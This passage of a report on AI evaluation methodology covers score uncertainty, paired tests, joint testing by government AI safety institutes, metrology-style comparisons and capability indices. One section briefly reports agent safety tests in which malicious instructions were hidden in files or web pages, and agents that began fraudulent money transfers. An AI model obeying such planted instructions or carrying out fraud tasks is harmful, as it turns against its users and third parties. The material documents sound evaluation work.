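ISED explains the problem by pointing out that the two models' intervals overlap. Overlap is a convenient warning sign, but requiring that intervals not overlap is too strict a test of whether two scores differ. On 1,000 items, the intervals are 80.5% to 85.2% and 84.8% to 88.9%. They overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference between the scores excludes zero. A registry that displays an interval next to each score should also calculate the interval for the difference when a reader selects two results.

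Running the same questions again reduces only part of the uncertainty. Models often give different answers to the same question, even at temperature 0, because of how providers process requests in batches, and repeated runs average out this variation. They do not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 100 questions, since another 100 of the same kind might suit one of the models better. Epoch AI's 16 runs of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond produce 3,168 answers. Treating those as answers to 3,168 separate questions would make the margin of error up to four times too narrow.

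### Testing the 5-point warning

The Evaluation Cards site uses a 5% threshold to decide when to warn that scores disagree. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold ignores sampling variance. The table shows the results of applying it to two models that each have an 85% chance of answering any question correctly.

| Items in the test | Chance of a gap above 5 points | Gap that chance would exceed only 5% of the time |
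|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48% | 14.0 points |
| 100 | 28% | 9.9 points |
| 500 | 2% | 4.4 points |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 3.1 points |
| 10,000 | almost none | 1.0 point |

On a test of 50 items, the rule would raise a warning about half the time when nothing is wrong. On a test of 10,000 items, it would not flag a 4-point gap, although chance almost never produces one that large.

In the 2023 dispute, the rule would have flagged LLaMA 65B but missed Falcon-40B, although the same difference in scoring affected both. That difference moved LLaMA 65B's score by 14.9 points. Falcon-40B scored 57.1% on MMLU with HELM and 52.7% with the LM Evaluation Harness, a gap of 4.4 points. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 1.2 points.

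The false alarms are less frequent when two testers run one model on exactly the same items, which is closer to how the site uses the rule. The items are then equally hard in both runs, and only the model's own inconsistency is left. If a model has a probability p of getting an item right, the chance that two runs agree on that item is:

p² + (1 − p)²

Two independent runs will agree 50% of the time on an item the model gets right half the time, and about 90% of the time on one it gets right 95% of the time. On WikiFact, the official HELM scores and the reruns agreed about 92% of the time. At that rate, around eight scores would change between runs of a 100-item test. If changes in either direction are equally likely, the total would move by more than 5 points about 7% of the time, compared with 28% in the table. The rate for another benchmark depends on how consistent the model is, which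 only repeated runs can show.

A better warning would compare the gap between two scores with its margin of error, calculated from the number of items. It would also need a minimum gap size, because on a very large test even a one-point gap can be statistically clear but too small to matter to a hospital. The main obstacle is that many records don't give the number of items, and taking it from the benchmark's description would give the wrong number for subsets such as GPQA Diamond. Even a good rule will raise some false alarms. With a 95% margin and 181 comparisons, about nine would trigger a warning by chance even if all the testers agreed.

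### Comparing the models item by item

The formula for the gap assumes that each model answered a different set of questions. If both answered the same questions, a paired test makes better use of the data. It uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

Suppose model A scores 85% and model B scores 87% on the same 1,000 items. Two very different patterns of answers could lie behind those scores:

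| | Mostly the same failures | Mostly different failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 840 | 760 |
| Only A right | 10 | 90 |
| Only B right | 30 | 110 |
| Both wrong | 120 | 40 |

If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. In the first pattern, B wins 30 of the 40 disagreements, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven only about 0.2% of the time. In the second, B wins 110 of 200, and the probability is about 18%. The first pattern is therefore strong evidence that B is better, while the second is weak evidence. The formula for separate sets of questions gives about 20% for both. This calculation is called McNemar's test, and it requires each model's score on every item.

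It also confirms that the gap between 83 and 87 out of 100 is not convincing by the usual 5% standard, whatever the pattern of answers. The strongest case for the second model is that it got right everything the first did, plus four more items. Even then, if the two models were equally good, all four items would favor the same model 12.5% of the time, the same probability as four coin tosses all landing the same way.

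The same reasoning gives limits for the agent results even without item-level data, because the totals determine the most and least favourable patterns of disagreement, and each pattern has its own probability.

| Comparison | Tasks solved | Most favourable pattern | Least favourable pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1: CORE-Agent against Claude Code | 23 and 19 of 45 | 12.5% | 64% |
| Opus 4.5: Claude Code against CORE-Agent | 35 and 19 of 45 | 0.003% | 1.1% |
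| GPT-5.4: Codex against Cocoa-Agent | 69 and 56 of 153 | 0.02% | 28% |

Claude Code's advantage for Opus 4.5 is convincing under any pattern. Its apparent disadvantage for Opus 4.1 is not, because that finding rests on four tasks and a single run with each scaffold. Claude Code may have made no difference to Opus 4.1, or even helped. The evidence that the better scaffold depends on the model is therefore weaker than the two percentages suggest, although Claude Code clearly helped Opus 4.5 far more than it helped Opus 4.1.

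The totals are not enough to answer the question for GPT-5.4. The true figure is probably nearer the favourable end, since both scaffolds use the same model and are likely to fail many of the same tasks, but confirming this would require the task-by-task results.

For tests that give partial credit, or average several attempts at each item, the paired method uses the differences between the two scores on each item:

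standard error of the gap = standard deviation of the differences ÷ √(number of items)

Repeated attempts at a question have to be averaged first, so that 16 attempts at one question count once. The method also assumes that the questions are independent. If a benchmark asks ten questions about one document, the formula understates the uncertainty.

A registry that stores only a hash and a score for each item can support these tests, provided that both testers compute the hash the same way. For CORE-Bench Hard, Princeton already publishes encrypted logs of its runs with instructions for decrypting them, so anyone could replace the ranges in the table for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 with exact figures.

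## Checking that different evaluators measure alike

A record describes what an evaluator meant to do, so it omits any fault the evaluator didn't notice. Two evaluators can therefore follow the same protocol, fill in every field and still get different scores for the same model. The most direct way to find such faults is to have several evaluators test one model on the same tasks and compare their results.

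Government institutes have run such checks three times, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. They worked through the same network that published the July 2026 advice for third-party evaluators, which used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

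### The pilot: three teams, one model

The US, UK and Singapore institutes ran the first exercise on Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They chose two older benchmarks on which models already did very well, because they wanted to learn about the process and not about the model. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text cannot answer. Its F1 score combines precision (the share of words in the model's answer that belong there) with recall (the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave):

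F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives these results:

| Institute | GSM8K accuracy | SQuAD 2.0 F1 | Prompt used for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, then 96.2% after debugging | 77.5% | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3% ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
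| US | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7% ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

On GSM8K, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, but their first scores were 6.5 points apart. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer and how many tokens the model could use for its reasoning. If the limit cuts a model off before it finishes, or the software picks out the wrong number, a good solution is marked wrong. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after the fix.

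The gaps on SQuAD 2.0 instead came from the prompts, which the teams had deliberately written differently. The US team had spent extra time improving its own, which put its score more than 5 points above Singapore's and more than 9 above the UK's. The institutes concluded that small differences in method can have a large effect on results. They also discussed registering experiments in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results.

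### Later exercises and the problem of grading

For the second exercise, the institutes agreed on prompts and software before testing. International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) describes tests of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in ten languages. The questions covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaking. Singapore ran all the tests, and a language model graded the answers. Each institute then checked the grades in the languages its staff knew.

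This design mainly tests the graders, because one team produced nearly all the answers. The automatic results looked fairly similar across languages, but human reviewers found errors in them, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Reviewers also interpreted the grading rules differently, even within a single language and with a detailed guide. Australia and Japan reran the Mandarin and Japanese tests to see whether the computing environment mattered, but the network's summary gives no figures for the difference.

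In a separate strand, the UK ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, and on a French benchmark of 13,000 prompts, with ten attempts at each. Several institutes then analysed the logs in Inspect. The common format saved them much of the work of reconciling results.

The third exercise covered agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The US is not among them, although the hacking tests used CAISI's version of Cybench.

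Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two unnamed models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious, some hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page, and others were harmless but easy to handle unsafely. Human annotators decided whether the agent had behaved safely, and two other models judged the same transcripts.

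| Measure | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Agents: share of tasks passed, by language | 33–57% (mean 46%) | 14–35% (mean 23%) |
| Judges: share of verdicts that differed from the human one, by language | 15–36% | 23–41% |

The judges were usually more lenient than the humans. In one task, an agent was asked to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as harmless. In other tasks, an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. The humans failed it for starting, while some judges passed it because it had not finished.

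Human annotators did not always agree with each other either. For example, they differed on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some tended to force a pass or a fail, while others more readily chose "not applicable". The pass rate divides passes by all tasks, so "not applicable" lowers it as much as a fail does. An annotator who gave that label to 16 tasks that a colleague would have marked as passes would lower the rate by about 10 points. Differences between annotators may therefore explain part of the gaps between languages.

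The UK led the other strand, on hacking. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier tasks. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and then varied the settings one at a time. Most of the changes made little difference. Rewording the agent's prompt or removing one of its tools had no significant effect, and a higher temperature worsened the performance of only one model. That model ran out of tokens on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit barely improved its success rate.

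These findings don't necessarily contradict the pilot, because the two exercises varied different things. In the pilot, one team's software was losing correct answers and another team had worked harder on its prompt. In the third exercise, the institutes made modest changes to a setup that already worked, and Cybench was so hard for both models that changing a setting could make little difference to their scores. The statistical analysis included terms for the benchmark, model, temperature, tokens, prompt and tools, but none for the institute that ran the test, so it cannot show how much scores depended on the institute.

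Over repeated attempts at Intercode's 79 tasks, one model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on 45 tasks, and the other did so on 39. A single attempt per task would therefore be a poor basis for comparing two teams' results. The uncertainty in the success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

### How measurement laboratories compare themselves

National measurement laboratories face a similar problem. If a kilogram in one country differs from a kilogram in another, trade suffers. Salzenstein, Wu and Pavlyuchenko (2025), in *The Critical Role of International Comparisons in Global Metrology System*, trace formal comparisons back to 1889, when the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) reported how each country's metre bar and kilogram differed from the international ones. Since 1999, an agreement between national laboratories has rested on key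 comparisons, which test the main measurement techniques in each field. BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021) sets out the procedure:

1. A committee of experts approves the comparison and one laboratory, the pilot, writes the protocol. The pilot registers the comparison in BIPM's public database before anyone starts measuring.
2. The pilot circulates an object, called a transfer standard, or sends one to each participant. Salzenstein and colleagues add that the pilot measures it repeatedly along the way to check that it has not drifted.
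3. Each laboratory reports its result with a full account of its uncertainty. The pilot leaves out any result that lacks one.
4. If a result looks odd, the pilot asks the laboratory to check for numerical errors, but does not say how large the anomaly is or in which direction it lies.
5. The pilot calculates a reference value from the results. It then reports each laboratory's deviation from that value, with a 95% uncertainty.
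6. After the participants and the committee have approved the report, it goes into the database.

A laboratory cannot withdraw a bad result unless the cause lay outside its performance, such as damage to the object. It can ask for a second comparison, which the database lists as a new one. If a bad result conflicts with what the laboratory says it can measure, and nobody has fixed the problem within six months, the regional organisation asks for the laboratory's entry to be greyed out. In November 2026, BIPM's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities* counted 1,288 key comparisons, 783 supplementary ones for more specialised needs, and 263 participants.

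Commercial laboratories do something similar on a larger scale, called proficiency testing. An organiser gives many laboratories the same thing to measure and compares each answer with a reference value or with the other laboratories' answers. Accreditation bodies expect calibration laboratories to take part regularly. ILAC, the international association of those bodies, counted over 114,600 accredited laboratories and over 810 accredited proficiency testing providers in October 2025 (*Update from the Secretariat*).

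Comparisons between laboratories have found errors. In a study of electronic noise published in 2006, one laboratory's result was far from the rest, and the laboratory later found a technical fault. In a 2013 comparison of instruments that count charged particles in air, some laboratories missed the reference value by more than their stated uncertainty, probably because they had overlooked some sources of error. In two later comparisons, many national laboratories were more accurate and gave more realistic uncertainties.

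Under BIPM's rules, Singapore would have learned only that something looked odd in the AI pilot. Because the fault lay in its own method, 89.9% would probably have stood, with 96.2% listed later as a separate result. The institutes instead published both figures, which is nearly as informative. But working together and seeing each other's scores makes it easier for evaluators to agree, and they can miss mistakes they share.

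### A score for agreement

Laboratories often reduce a comparison between two results to one number:

E = (x₁ − x₂) ÷ √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results, and U₁ and U₂ are their expanded uncertainties, meaning the margin on either side of each result that gives a 95% interval, usually about twice the standard error. An absolute value of E above 1 is a sign that the results differ by more than their uncertainties can explain.

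Suppose one evaluator reports 62 ± 4 for a model and another reports 71 ± 5:

E = (62 − 71) ÷ √(4² + 5²) = −9 ÷ 6.4 ≈ −1.4

The absolute value is 1.4, so the evaluators disagree and should look for a cause. If the second evaluator had reported 68 ± 5, the absolute value would have been 0.9 and the gap could have been due to chance.

A reader has to know what "±" means to use the formula. The pilot's margins on GSM8K match one standard error for a single pass through the benchmark's 1,319 test questions, so the expanded uncertainties are about twice as large. Singapore's results came without a margin, but a reader can calculate one the same way.

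| Comparison in the pilot | Gap | Absolute value of E |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, US and Singapore, before debugging | 6.5 points | 3.3 |
| GSM8K, US and Singapore, after debugging | 0.2 points | 0.1 |
| GSM8K, US and UK | 1.6 points | 1.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0, US and UK | 9.4 points | 9.4 |

The third row is a borderline case, and the formula probably makes E too low there. It treats the two scores as coming from different questions, but both teams used the same ones. The scores differ by about 21 questions. If half of the questions missed in the US run were also missed in the UK run, an item-by-item comparison would give an E of about 1.3. A small difference in method therefore probably remained after the debugging. The cause could be the worked examples, since the UK did not use the set that the US and Singapore shared.

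An evaluator can also pass the test by reporting a wide margin of uncertainty. If the second evaluator in the worked example had reported 71 ± 9, the absolute value of E would have fallen to 0.9 with both scores unchanged. This is one reason BIPM asks for an itemised account of the uncertainty. A registry that published E scores would need to ask how each evaluator had calculated its margin, or calculate the margins itself from item-level data.

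### Where the analogy with laboratories fails

AI evaluation has no agreed reference value. In a key comparison, the reference value also comes from the participants' own results, but they are all trying to measure one well-defined quantity. On SQuAD 2.0, the US score is the best evidence of what the model can do, but it would look like the outlier if the average of the three scores were the reference. That average is 77.8%, almost exactly Singapore's result. The problem is worse for safety tests, because the human verdict serves as the reference and the humans disagree. The 15–36% gap between one judge model and the annotators therefore reflects both the judge's mistakes and real ambiguity in the tasks. E avoids part of the problem because it compares two evaluators directly, but it cannot show which of them is right.

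The object under test may also change. A metal weight is stable enough to travel for months, and the pilot laboratory can check it on the way, but a hosted model can change without notice. An open model is a better transfer standard because every team can download the same file, even if they serve it differently. For a hosted model, the organiser could run the same small set of items at the start, middle and end of the exercise and discard the comparison if the scores shift. AI evaluators have the advantage that all the teams can test at once, whereas BIPM allows up to 18 months for an object to travel between laboratories.

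Elicitation is the hardest part to fit in, because a capability test partly measures the evaluator's skill at getting good answers from a model. The laboratory rules help here, since BIPM does not require participants to use identical methods. A key comparison is meant to test what each laboratory can do with its own. An AI exercise could have two rounds. In the first, every team would use the same fixed setup, and an E above 1 would point to a bug or an undocumented difference. In the second, each team would try to get the model's best performance, and a large E would show that some teams are better at it than others. The pilot did a little of both, finding a fault on GSM8K and a difference in effort on SQuAD 2.0.

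A registry could organise such rounds for the evaluators who contribute to it. It would need items that no participant had seen, much as NIST keeps its test data from developers. Each team would submit its scores and margins before seeing anyone else's, and the registry would publish all of them. At the mid-range price used earlier, ten teams running 1,000 short questions each would spend about $10 in total on model fees, so most of the cost would be staff time. Agent tasks would cost far more, and the third exercise suggests that each team should attempt every task about five times.

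### Accrediting the testers

Buyers who can't check an evaluator's work may look for a certificate instead. In May 2026, Singapore announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme for firms that test AI applications. According to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), the AI Verify Foundation, the government-owned non-profit that runs the programme, said businesses struggle to find capable AI testing firms without a clear definition of a qualified one. Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, said many testers may only run public benchmarks or generic jailbreak prompts against a client's system.

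The programme opened on 14 October. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) names the first five accredited firms as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors check a firm's stated testing services against guidelines such as the government's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. They also look at the firm's track record, finances, capacity and declared scope of business. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months.

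Accreditation shows that a firm convinced assessors it can do a particular kind of test. At the launch, the head of the government agency behind the scheme pointed out that accreditation does not show that the firm can test every kind of AI system. It also does not guarantee that a system the firm has tested is safe. The foundation excludes later updates to the system, newly emerging risks and problems caused by connecting it to other software.

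None of the published criteria requires a firm to test the same system as its competitors and compare the results. Two accredited firms could therefore give a hospital very different scores for the same chatbot, and the scheme might not detect the difference. Calibration laboratories must pass an assessment too, but their accreditors also expect regular proficiency tests. Singapore could add a similar requirement when firms apply to renew their accreditation.

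Common standards would help, but evaluators would still need to compare their results. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking generative AI and for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The standard is meant to make results easier to reproduce and compare. The US and Singapore teams in the pilot had already agreed on much of their method, including the worked examples, but their first results still differed by 6.5 points.

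A registry can record a tester's accreditation if it also gives the scope and expiry date, because a firm accredited for one type of test may submit results from another. It should record accreditation in a separate field from independence, because an accredited firm may be paid by the company that built the system.

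## Putting results from different tests on one scale

Most results in a registry come from different tests because few models have been run on the same ones. Readers still want to know which model is better overall, but different methods of combining scores can give different answers from the same data.

Suppose a registry holds four scores. Model X scored 80% on test A and 50% on test B. Model Y took only test A and scored 60%. Model Z took only test B and scored 30%. A reader wants to know whether Y or Z is better.

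### Averages, ranks and weighted indices

The simplest method is to average each model's available scores. That gives X 65%, Y 60% and Z 30%, so Y looks twice as good as Z. But X did much worse on test B than on test A, which suggests that B is harder and that taking it lowered Z's average. Averages work better when every model has taken every test, but they still count a percentage point the same on every test. A test with scores from 20% to 90% therefore affects the ranking far more than one with scores from 85% to 95%.

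Average ranks remove that problem. Y came second on test A and Z came second on test B, so they tie. A win rate, such as the "mean win rate" in older HELM data, is similar. It is the share of other models that a model beats on each test, averaged over the tests. Both methods ignore the size of the gaps between scores, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 40.

Ranks also depend on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose model P beats model Q by 90% to 80% on one test, and Q beats P by 70% to 60% on another. Each has an average rank of 1.5. Then someone adds model R, which scores 85% on the first test and 40% on the second. P still averages 1.5, but Q is now third on the first test and averages 2. P now leads, although nobody retested P or Q. In a registry that receives new models every week, rankings would change for this reason alone.

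A weighted index is an average in which someone decides how much each test counts. Version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis gives a quarter of the weight to each of four categories:

| Category | Tests and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
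| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Because the firm runs the tests itself, it can avoid the gaps that Y and Z have. It sets the weights by its own judgement of what matters, so a reader with other priorities could reasonably choose different ones.

The weights also make some items count much more than others. CritPt has 40 problems and a weight of 10%, so each problem is worth a quarter of an index point. HLE-Diamond has the same weight but 1,000 questions, so each is worth a hundredth of a point. The coding and science tests together have 308 tasks and make up half the index. If a model solved about half the tasks in each test, the choice of tasks alone could give its index score a standard error of up to 1.5 points. A one-point lead is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, although comparing two models on the same tasks is usually more precise than this standard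 error suggests.

AA-Briefcase needs an extra step because it has no percentage score. Its results come partly from judges who compare two models' work on the same task. The firm turns the results into an Elo rating, a system best known from chess, and then into a share of the test's weight:

share earned = (Elo − 500) ÷ 2,000, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1

GPT-5.5, at its medium setting, has a fixed rating of 1,000 to anchor the scale, and that rating is worth 3.75 of the 15 available points. Elo ratings shift as new models join, so the firm keeps old index scores stable by freezing each model's rating when it adds the model.

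Changes of version are harder to deal with. When version 4.1 came out in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 first with 60 points. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1 with new grading models, which slightly raised the scores of unchanged models, and Claude Opus 5 led with 63. In November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* put Claude Fable 5.2 first with 65. Charting these scores as one series would be misleading, because the graders changed between the first two and version 5.0.1 no longer includes τ³-Banking, one of the tests in the August version. A registry should therefore treat each index version as a separate metric. It should also store the component scores where available, so that readers can apply their own weights.

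### Linking tests through a shared model

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it allows examiners to compare students who sat different exams. Its two-parameter formula is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- P is the probability that a model gets an item right.
- θ (theta) is the model's ability.
- b is the item's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance.
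- a is the item's slope, or discrimination. The higher it is, the more sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty.
- exp(x) means e to the power x.

Rearranging the formula makes it easier to use by hand:

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = a(θ − b)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success. It is 0 at 50%, positive above that and negative below.

Y and Z can be compared by treating each test as one large item with a slope of 1 and using the score as P. Only differences between abilities matter, so X's ability can be set to 0.

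1. X's 80% on test A is a log-odds of 1.39, so A's difficulty is −1.39. X's 50% on test B is a log-odds of 0, so B's difficulty is 0.
2. Y's 60% on test A is a log-odds of 0.41. Y's ability is −1.39 + 0.41 = −0.98.
3. Z's 30% on test B is a log-odds of −0.85. Z's ability is 0 − 0.85 = −0.85.

Z comes out slightly above Y, the opposite of what the simple average suggested. But the comparison depends entirely on X, the only model that took both tests. Suppose X had scored 76% on test A. Its log-odds there would be 1.15, test A's estimated difficulty would rise to −1.15, and Y's estimated ability would rise to −0.75. Y would then rank above Z, although neither model's score had changed. This happens whenever X's score on test A is below 77.8%.

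A change of that size can easily happen by chance. If test A has 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for X's score of 80% runs from 71% to 87%. Chance affects all four scores and their errors combine, so both tests would need about 4,100 questions to distinguish a gap this small between Y and Z from chance.

The result also depends on the slopes. If test A had a slope of 2 and test B a slope of 1, Y's ability would be −0.49 and Y would clearly lead. One shared model is not enough to estimate the slopes, so the example uses assumed values.

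Using more shared models reduces these problems and can show when something is wrong. Suppose model W scored 70% on test A and 60% on test B. X's scores imply that A is easier than B by 1.39, but W's imply a difference of only 0.44. Averaging the two estimates puts Y ahead of Z by 0.34. The estimates might differ this much by chance, but the tests might also draw on different abilities, or X might have seen some of test A's questions.

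*Messier* (2026), which describes a collection of agent results from many benchmarks, warns that its ability estimates are comparable only between models tested on meaningfully overlapping sets of benchmarks. The estimates for rarely tested models should not be read as global rankings.

### Fitting the formula to single questions

With item-level data, researchers can estimate a difficulty and a slope for every question, provided they have enough models and the models' answers vary enough. If every model gets a question right, the best-fitting difficulty goes to minus infinity. If all the stronger models get a question right and all the weaker ones get it wrong, the best-fitting slope is infinite. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) discusses both problems for a suite of 5,255 items from safety benchmarks, many of which contributed little information about a given model.

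Batzner and colleagues analyzed Every Eval Ever with a simpler version that sets every slope to 1 and estimates only abilities and difficulties.

| Test | Items | Models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 69 |
| Wordle Arena | 63 | 46 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 55 |

They fitted each test separately, so the three sets of difficulties are not properly linked on one scale. Each set measures how hard the items were for the models that took that test. Wordle Arena is probably harder than GPQA Diamond, as they conclude, but the same pattern could appear if weaker models had taken Wordle Arena. Fitting all three tests together would settle the question if enough models had taken more than one of them.

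Adding new tests to an existing scale raises another problem. If researchers refit everything whenever a test arrives, the cost grows and the old ability estimates move. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains* (2026), borrowed a solution from educational testing called fixed parameter calibration:

1. They fit the formula to a first test, using the answers of many reference models.
2. They pick a small set of that test's questions, called anchors, to represent the rest. They group similar questions together and take the most typical one from each group.
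3. When a new test arrives, they estimate the parameters of its questions but leave those of the old anchors unchanged. They then choose anchors for the new test.
4. A new model answers only the anchors. Its answers give its ability, and the ability predicts its score on the full tests.

Their version of the formula gives each model several abilities instead of one. They tried it on 395 models across six tests, and on 428 models across the 57 subjects of MMLU, adding the tests or subjects one at a time in random order. With 100 anchors per test, the predictions were off by 2–3 percentage points on average. The six tests together then use 600 questions instead of 28,859, or about 2%.

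The saving is real, but most of it comes simply from asking fewer questions. The advantage over a plain random sample shrinks as the sample grows:

| Questions per test, six-test suite | Agreement with the full ranking, random sample | Agreement, fixed anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Agreement is a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order. A registry that can run 200 questions per test could use random samples with almost no loss. An error of 2–3 points is larger than many of the gaps between leading models, so the method is better at placing a model roughly than at ranking two models with similar scores.

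Errors grew substantially when Habba and colleagues used the questions with the highest discrimination as anchors instead of a representative set. On the six-test suite, the results were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable at around 100, although 25 were enough for MMLU. All three data sets that Batzner and colleagues analysed have fewer than 100 models.

The experiment drew its models from existing leaderboards, so it does not show what would happen with a model much stronger than any of them. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) addresses this problem. Its method keeps a question as an anchor if at least one model in the reference group succeeds on it between 20% and 80% of the time. A new model outside the group's range may have almost no anchors near its level, which makes its ability estimate imprecise. The paper proposes generating new questions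 at the model's level on demand and attaching them to the scale.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch's index needs linking because many of the hundreds of models it covers are missing results on some benchmarks. It applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks, as in the example with X, Y and Z. Epoch estimates each model's capability (its ECI score) and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together from the pattern of scores.

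Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows the effect of slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4), WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore good at separating models whose ability is near its difficulty, but of little use for models well above or below it.

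The scale has no natural units, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and expresses all other scores relative to them. In theory, a ten-point rise means the same gain in capability anywhere on the scale. On any one benchmark, that rise multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor, about 2.2 for WeirdML and 8 for ARC-AGI.

Epoch adjusts each benchmark's scale, then includes a model in the index only if at least four of its adjusted scores lie between 10% and 90%. Epoch recently moved to a Bayesian method, which estimates a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope at once. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty as one reason for the change. Epoch now publishes a 90% interval with each score, except for the two anchor models, whose values it has fixed.

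Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 on 11 November. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, had earlier put GPT-6 Astra first with 166. The two scores may come from different fits. Epoch refits the index as new data arrive, which can change a model's score even if nobody has retested it. Fixed anchors would avoid this but would also preserve any early mistake about how hard a benchmark is. A registry that quotes an ECI score should give the date.

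According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind funded *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, and some DeepMind safety researchers worked on it. The index ranks Google DeepMind's models. Epoch has full rights over the index and publishes the code, so outsiders can check for bias.

### Several abilities in one number

The most basic objection to an index is that it reduces several abilities to one number. Raschka, who tracks the Intelligence Index on a personal website, lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 overall, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general ability, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. The total would mislead someone buying a model for laboratory work, since the science score is only half as high.

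Epoch AI argues that scores on different benchmarks mostly rise and fall together. Across 17 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis, which finds the few underlying dimensions that account for most of the variation in a table. The first dimension captured about half the variance, and its main benchmarks all had positive weights.

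The second dimension was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it did well on agent tasks and worse on vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

This is good evidence that a general index is informative, but it probably overstates how well one number describes current models. The analysis filled gaps in the table with estimates from similar cases, which tends to make data look simpler than they are. Much of the correlation must also come from comparing old models with new ones, since the new ones are better at nearly everything. A correlation over several years could hide differences between two models released in the same month.

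It also matters why the scores move together. One possibility Epoch describes is that a single underlying ability drives them all. Another is that developers work on every skill separately because customers want them all. The benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases, but a high index score would give the hospital much more reason to expect good performance on untested medical tasks if a single ability drives the scores. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence that developers work on each skill separately.

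A profile, meaning a separate score for each area, keeps more of this information. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how Epoch builds one. It keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from its mathematics or software scores alone. The result can reverse a ranking, as in Lee's figures:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
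| General index | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

Astra led overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but a software company would have had good reason to prefer Fable 5.1. Epoch's profiles cannot show whether models are improving faster at mathematics than at software, because Epoch scales each area to rise at the same pace as the general index. The profiles also use fewer benchmarks than the general index, with a minimum of two per area.

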